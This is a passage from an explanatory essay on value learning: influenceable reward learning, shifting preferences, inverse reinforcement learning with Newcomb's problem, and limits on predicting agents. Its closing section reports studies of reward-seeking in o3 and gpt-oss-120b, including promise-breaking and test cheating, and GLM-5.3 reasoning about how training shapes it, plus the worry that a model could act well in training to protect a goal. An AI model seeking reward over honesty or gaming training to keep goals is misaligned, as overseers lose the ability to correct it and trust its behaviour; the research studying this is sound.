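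Direct learning is especially vulnerable to such mistakes. It needs a probability for each piece of feedback given each goal the user might have. The agent can't learn these probabilities from experience, because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to supply them. Suppose a robot starts undecided between cooking and washing, and its designer assumed the user's answers are independent and right 90% of the time. Three answers of "cook" raise the probability of cooking to about 99.9%. If the user was only agreeing with whatever the robot seemed to be doing, the right probability is still 50%. The robot might then dismiss a sincere correction from the user as a slip.

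A learning process that the robot can't influence can still be a bad one. *Reward function learning* points out that a robot can learn what an adult wants and do the opposite, or follow an infant who answers at random, without influencing what it learns. In the discussion, a participant proposed separating the part of an AI that learns values from the part that acts, and having it ask the most informative questions. Armstrong worried that it might find a series of questions that led people to ask for a lobotomy. The participant replied that if the AI updates its beliefs properly, it can't expect any series of questions to shift them in a particular direction. Armstrong noted that this is what "unriggable" means. The participant agreed that the proposal would fail if the AI became confident of something false about people's preferences.

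Recent work examines specific errors of this kind. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is about learners that assume a person wants something for its own sake when she wants it as a means to something else. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that people already know what they like. A viewer may try many genres before she discovers that she enjoys thrillers, so her early choices are poor evidence of her taste.

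*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to make people fit the model instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of behaviours, and the learner usually assumes that they prefer the one with the higher total reward. The paper describes training and interfaces that encourage people to compare behaviours the way the learner assumes. The aim is to change how people express their preferences without changing their underlying reward function. This would reduce the mismatch, but it is hard to verify that the reward function stays the same because the learner can't observe it.

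### When the owner's preferences change

All the uninfluenceable methods require a fact about what the owner wants, or would have wanted, that the robot can't alter. Armstrong doubts that a suitable fact always exists. When an AI asks someone about her preferences, both of them learn something about those preferences, and she may also form new ones. He argues that these effects can't be cleanly separated, and that people need to form new preferences because their existing ones are contradictory and incomplete.

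Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose reward function can change at every step. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, influencing him is worthwhile from the third step onwards. If it judges every step by his final view, influencing him is worthwhile after a single step. If it judges every step by his initial view, it does not influence him, but it would also keep an existing conspiracy theorist as he was, even if he later changed his mind.

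Relying on initial preferences does not always prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

Making the AI short-sighted can remove the incentive to influence Bob, but it can create other incentives. A recommender that considers only the next click will offer clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it because clickbait erodes the user's trust.

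The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but in his case it also rules out everything except doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive standard exists. They are cautiously optimistic, though, because people often help one another acceptably without one.

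*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes maximising a person's estimated well-being within limits set by her *meta-preferences*, meaning her preferences about how the system may change her. These might limit how far the system can shift her beliefs, or whether it can shape what she comes to care about. This would protect Bob if he objected in advance to being turned into a conspiracy theorist. But the system also has to learn his meta-preferences, and if it can change them, it can loosen its own limits.

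## When an observer infers preferences from choices

A value learner can use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer what someone wants from what she does, without asking her. An ordinary reinforcement learner looks for behaviour that earns a high reward, while an inverse learner looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that designers often prefer this to having a system copy the behaviour. A system that has learned the goal can do better than the person it watched, and can pursue the goal in situations where it never saw her act.

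The first methods looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later ones assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better acts more often but not always:

P(a | R) = exp(β · Q(a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(b))

Q(a) is the expected reward from act a under a candidate reward function R, the sum runs over all available acts b, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best act. The learner favours reward functions that make the observed acts probable. But calculating Q(a) requires knowing how the person works out each act's consequences, and decision theories differ on how to do this when someone has predicted the act.

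### A one-boxer who seems to dislike money

*Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* describes a learner that watches people face Newcomb's problem and assumes that everyone follows causal decision theory (CDT). CDT recommends that anyone who wants more money take the extra $1,000. The learner therefore correctly infers that two-boxers like money, but it also infers that one-boxers want less of it, when they actually want more.

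If people can also take neither box, someone who disliked money would do so, since box B might contain a million. A one-boxer doesn't, so the learner can rule out that she simply dislikes money. But it still can't conclude that she likes money, because it expects anyone who does to take both boxes.

The learner then has to look for stranger preferences. Let u be her utility for each sum of money and p her credence that box B is full. If she follows CDT and takes one box, then

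p × [u($1,000,000) − u($1,001,000)] + (1 − p) × [u($0) − u($1,000)] ≥ 0.

At least one of the brackets must be zero or more. She might, for example, want exactly a million dollars and consider any further money a nuisance. An assistant that believed this would do her less harm than one that tried to make her poor, but it would still turn down money she wanted.

Allowing for noise helps less than one might expect. Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses, that she values each dollar at +1 or at −1, and she has only the two original options. Under the formula for noisy rationality, seeing her pass up x dollars multiplies the odds that she dislikes money by exp(βx), and seeing her accept x dollars divides them by the same amount. One-boxing once, which passes up $1,000, therefore cancels out the evidence from a hundred occasions on which she picked up a free $10 bill.

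### Repairing the inference

*Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* considers six repairs and doubts that any of them easily solves the problem. One appeals to the fact that one-boxers make more money in the long run. But the learner has to explain why someone turned down $1,000, and CDT doesn't count the advantages of being the kind of person who turns it down. The learner could instead evaluate the decision to become a one-boxer. That amounts to assuming that people follow functional decision theory (FDT), so the learner would misread anyone who follows CDT.

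A more promising repair is to infer the decision theory along with the preferences. With an accurate predictor that models how people decide, the possibilities are:

| | Follows CDT | Follows EDT or FDT |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes money** | takes both boxes | takes one box |
| **Dislikes money** | takes one box | takes both boxes |

Each choice fits two kinds of people, so the learner's conclusion depends on what it believed beforehand. Suppose it thinks that 60% of people follow CDT, whatever they feel about money. If it starts out 99% sure that a person likes money and sees her take one box, its confidence falls only to 98.5%. If it starts out undecided, the same choice leaves it 60% sure that she dislikes money.

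Simpler choices can resolve this ambiguity. If nobody has predicted whether she will pick up a $10 bill, all the theories recommend picking it up if she wants it. Once the learner has seen her do so, it can use Newcomb's problem to find out how she decides. This works for money, but according to the post, simple choices probably don't reveal everything people value. Some of what people care about may matter mainly in their dealings with others who anticipate what they will do, and the learner can't infer those values without considering how people decide.

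Averaging over many situations works only if problems like Newcomb's don't dominate. If the person is only noisily rational, the amounts at stake matter as well as the number of choices. The learner could also examine how the person internally evaluates her options, but according to the post this is circular, because recognising which evaluations express her true utility is almost the same task as inferring her preferences.

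One commenter asked how common such problems are. Another replied that any wrong model of how people choose can produce the same error, even without them. For example, people often underestimate how long their work will take. A learner that doesn't account for this may infer that they enjoy missing deadlines.

### When the person knows she is being watched

So far, the one-boxer has ignored the learner. But suppose she knows that it will later give her a benefit worth V dollars if it decides that she likes money. At an accuracy of 0.99, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000 to someone who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) or FDT. Adding V to the second figure makes two-boxing better once V exceeds $979,000. For a predictor with accuracy r, the threshold is

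V > (2r − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

which is $199,000 at r = 0.6. She may therefore give up most of a million dollars to avoid being taken for someone who doesn't want it. Listeners who skip songs they like are doing the same thing on a much smaller scale.

The learner's rule was that taking two boxes means she likes money and taking one box means she doesn't. Once people know about this rule, whether their choices still support it depends on what the benefit is. The table compares a benefit that everyone wants, such as good medical care, with a cash payment, which someone who dislikes money would rather avoid. As before, that person values each dollar at −1.

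| | No benefit | Wanted by all, worth $1,000 to $979,000 | Wanted by all, worth over $979,000 | Cash, over $979,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likes money, CDT** | both | both | both | both |
| **Likes money, EDT or FDT** | one | one | both | both |
| **Dislikes money, CDT** | one | both | both | one |
| **Dislikes money, EDT or FDT** | both | both | both | one |

If the benefit is moderate and everyone wants it, only people who like money still take one box, so the learner is wrong about every one-boxer. If the benefit is larger, everybody takes both boxes, and their choices provide no information about their preferences. The learner may still be right about most of them, but only because most people like money.

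An interpretation, like a prediction, is consistent if it is true of people who know about it and respond to it. The learner's rule in the last column is consistent because exactly those who like money take both boxes. The rule rests on a false belief about how people decide, but no observation would show that the belief is false.

The opposite rule, "one box means she likes money", can also be consistent, and at a much lower price. Suppose the learner pays cash to one-boxers. A CDT follower who likes money will take one box if the payment is more than $1,000, because her act causes the payment. A good predictor will foresee this and fill box B. CDT followers who dislike money will take both boxes to avoid the payment. The rule is then right about everyone, and those who like money will probably get the million as well.

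With cash payments above $979,000, both rules are consistent, because people's behaviour would confirm whichever one the learner started with. One of the rules still costs nearly everybody a great deal of money. Two forecasts are consistent in the same way for the conforming agent who faces transparent boxes.

The post raises the concern that the mere prospect of a powerful, naive learner could make people less cooperative. Someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma gives up a sure gain, so such a learner would infer that she doesn't want it. The learner might also realise that its way of learning was causing harm, which would give it a reason to change or remove that method. Here the people it watches steer what it learns, unlike in riggable learning, where the learner does so itself.

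### What behaviour leaves open

An observer who knew how a person would behave in every situation would still not know what she wants. To show this, Armstrong and Mindermann split an explanation of behaviour into two parts: a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her intelligence, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains her policy π if p(R) = π.

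Any reward function at all can be part of such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs π. Scientists usually dismiss explanations like this by preferring simpler ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- She wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
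- She is perfectly rational, and at every moment wants to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational, and at every moment does what she least wants to do.

Each of these explanations is only slightly longer than a description of the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than the description, because it has to reproduce the behaviour.

Sensible explanations have a further problem. Define the reversed planner −p by

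−p(R) = p(−R).

If (p, R) explains her behaviour, then so does (−p, −R), which takes only a few more symbols to write down. Someone who wants money and is fairly good at getting it behaves just like someone who hates money and is equally good at defeating her own wishes. A learner that relied on simplicity could hardly tell the two apart, and acting on the wrong preferences would be disastrous.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and change their own minds about it. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem of the twin doesn't depend on it and requires only a programming language in which reversing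 a sign is easy.

The learner therefore needs what the paper calls *normative assumptions*, assumptions about people's goals or rationality that observation can't supply. The learner could infer the one-boxer's attitude to money from the $10 bill only because it assumed that people pick up free money when they want it. Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA proposal makes a similar assumption when it measures how much better someone pursues a goal than a random policy would. This excludes the twin, who does much worse than chance at getting what she supposedly wants.

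Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's motives, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. A designer could try to write those assumptions down. But a learner that starts with the wrong ones can't count on more observation to correct them, because the theorem holds even for a learner that has made every possible observation.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

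Even an observer who knows someone's goal, and knows that she pursues it competently, can't always predict what she will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an observer who sees an AI system's decisions, their results and the utility it receives, and has to predict what the system will do in a new environment. They assume that the system maximises expected utility according to its own causal model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was trained.

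In their main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Doctors then want to use the system for people who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen, but they disagree about these new patients:

| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
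|---|---|---|
| **Original patients, both models** | 40% | 60% |
| **New patients, first model** | 20% | 80% |
| **New patients, second model** | 80% | 40% |

The observer can't tell which model the system has learned, so it can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

It can still put limits on the answer. Among the original patients with good blood pressure, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. These patients make up 40% of the population, so they contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the advantage of treatment 1. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure, and they could shift the advantage by up to 0.6 in either direction. The total advantage therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8.

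Bellot and colleagues prove when such limits are tight enough to rule out a decision. Suppose a fraction q of the original cases already had the condition that will now apply to everyone. If two decisions succeeded in those cases at rates s and s*, and the observer knows nothing else about the new cases, it can rule out the second decision when

s − s* > (1 − q)/q.

This is possible only if q is above one half. If 80% of the original patients had had good blood pressure, a difference of more than 25 percentage points would have been enough, and the system would predictably have chosen treatment 1.

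Watching the system in several environments can narrow the limits if the system's model is accurate in all of them. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that knows something has changed but not how. In that case, the observer can't rule out any decision because it doesn't know how the system will imagine the change.

These limits apply even under assumptions that favour the observer, and one of those assumptions fails for a one-boxer. The framework evaluates policies with Pearl's "do" operator, as CDT does, so the observer would declare one-boxing impossible. If it then saw an agent one-box, it would repeat the value learner's mistake, because it would have to conclude that the agent had misunderstood the boxes or wanted something other than money.

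### AI models in training

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is in a position somewhat like the watched one-boxer's. An automated grader scores what the model does, and training reinforces whatever scores well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that has learned to aim for high scores may behave exactly like one that does what the developers intend, and an observer then can't tell from behaviour alone which kind of model it is.

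Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test how much a model seeks reward by changing what it believes. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task and developers who value honesty. The other copy's documents describe a grader that rewards honesty and developers who value finishing the task. The more the copies' choices differ in the direction the grader would reward, the more *reward-seeking* the original model was. Stating the preferences in a prompt would be less reliable, because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose whatever they think the tester wants to see.

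The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty |
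|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the striking result is how honest it became when it believed the grader valued honesty. Later versions also sided with the grader more on programming style, such as which quotation marks to use, on average across 14 sets of tasks. In another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

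This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader cause the behaviour, at least in the tasks tested, but much weaker evidence that the model cares how training will change it. A model might want approval for its own sake, or because approval protects some other goal from modification. Only in the second case would the model be taking its later preferences into account when it chooses, and Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish the two cases.

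The language model GLM-5.3 comes closer. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe noticing, in transcripts of standard tests, that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. They call this *update-aware reasoning*. For example, the model considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later, and took this into account in deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to, and the tests didn't mention training.

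Here GLM-5.3 does treat its present act as a cause of later preferences, as an agent in a goal loop would. The evidence is a set of examples, not a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show that the model would have acted differently without this reasoning. The model also seemed to believe that its developers intended the goals it was protecting.

The same reasoning could lead a model to protect a goal that its developers would want to remove. The model could behave well during training so that training didn't change the goal, then pursue it afterwards. Like the one-boxer who takes both boxes for the sake of V, it would give up something now to influence what the observer does later. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's habit developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. They urge developers to look for the habit throughout training, because a finished model that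 had protected a bad goal might look just like one that never had it.
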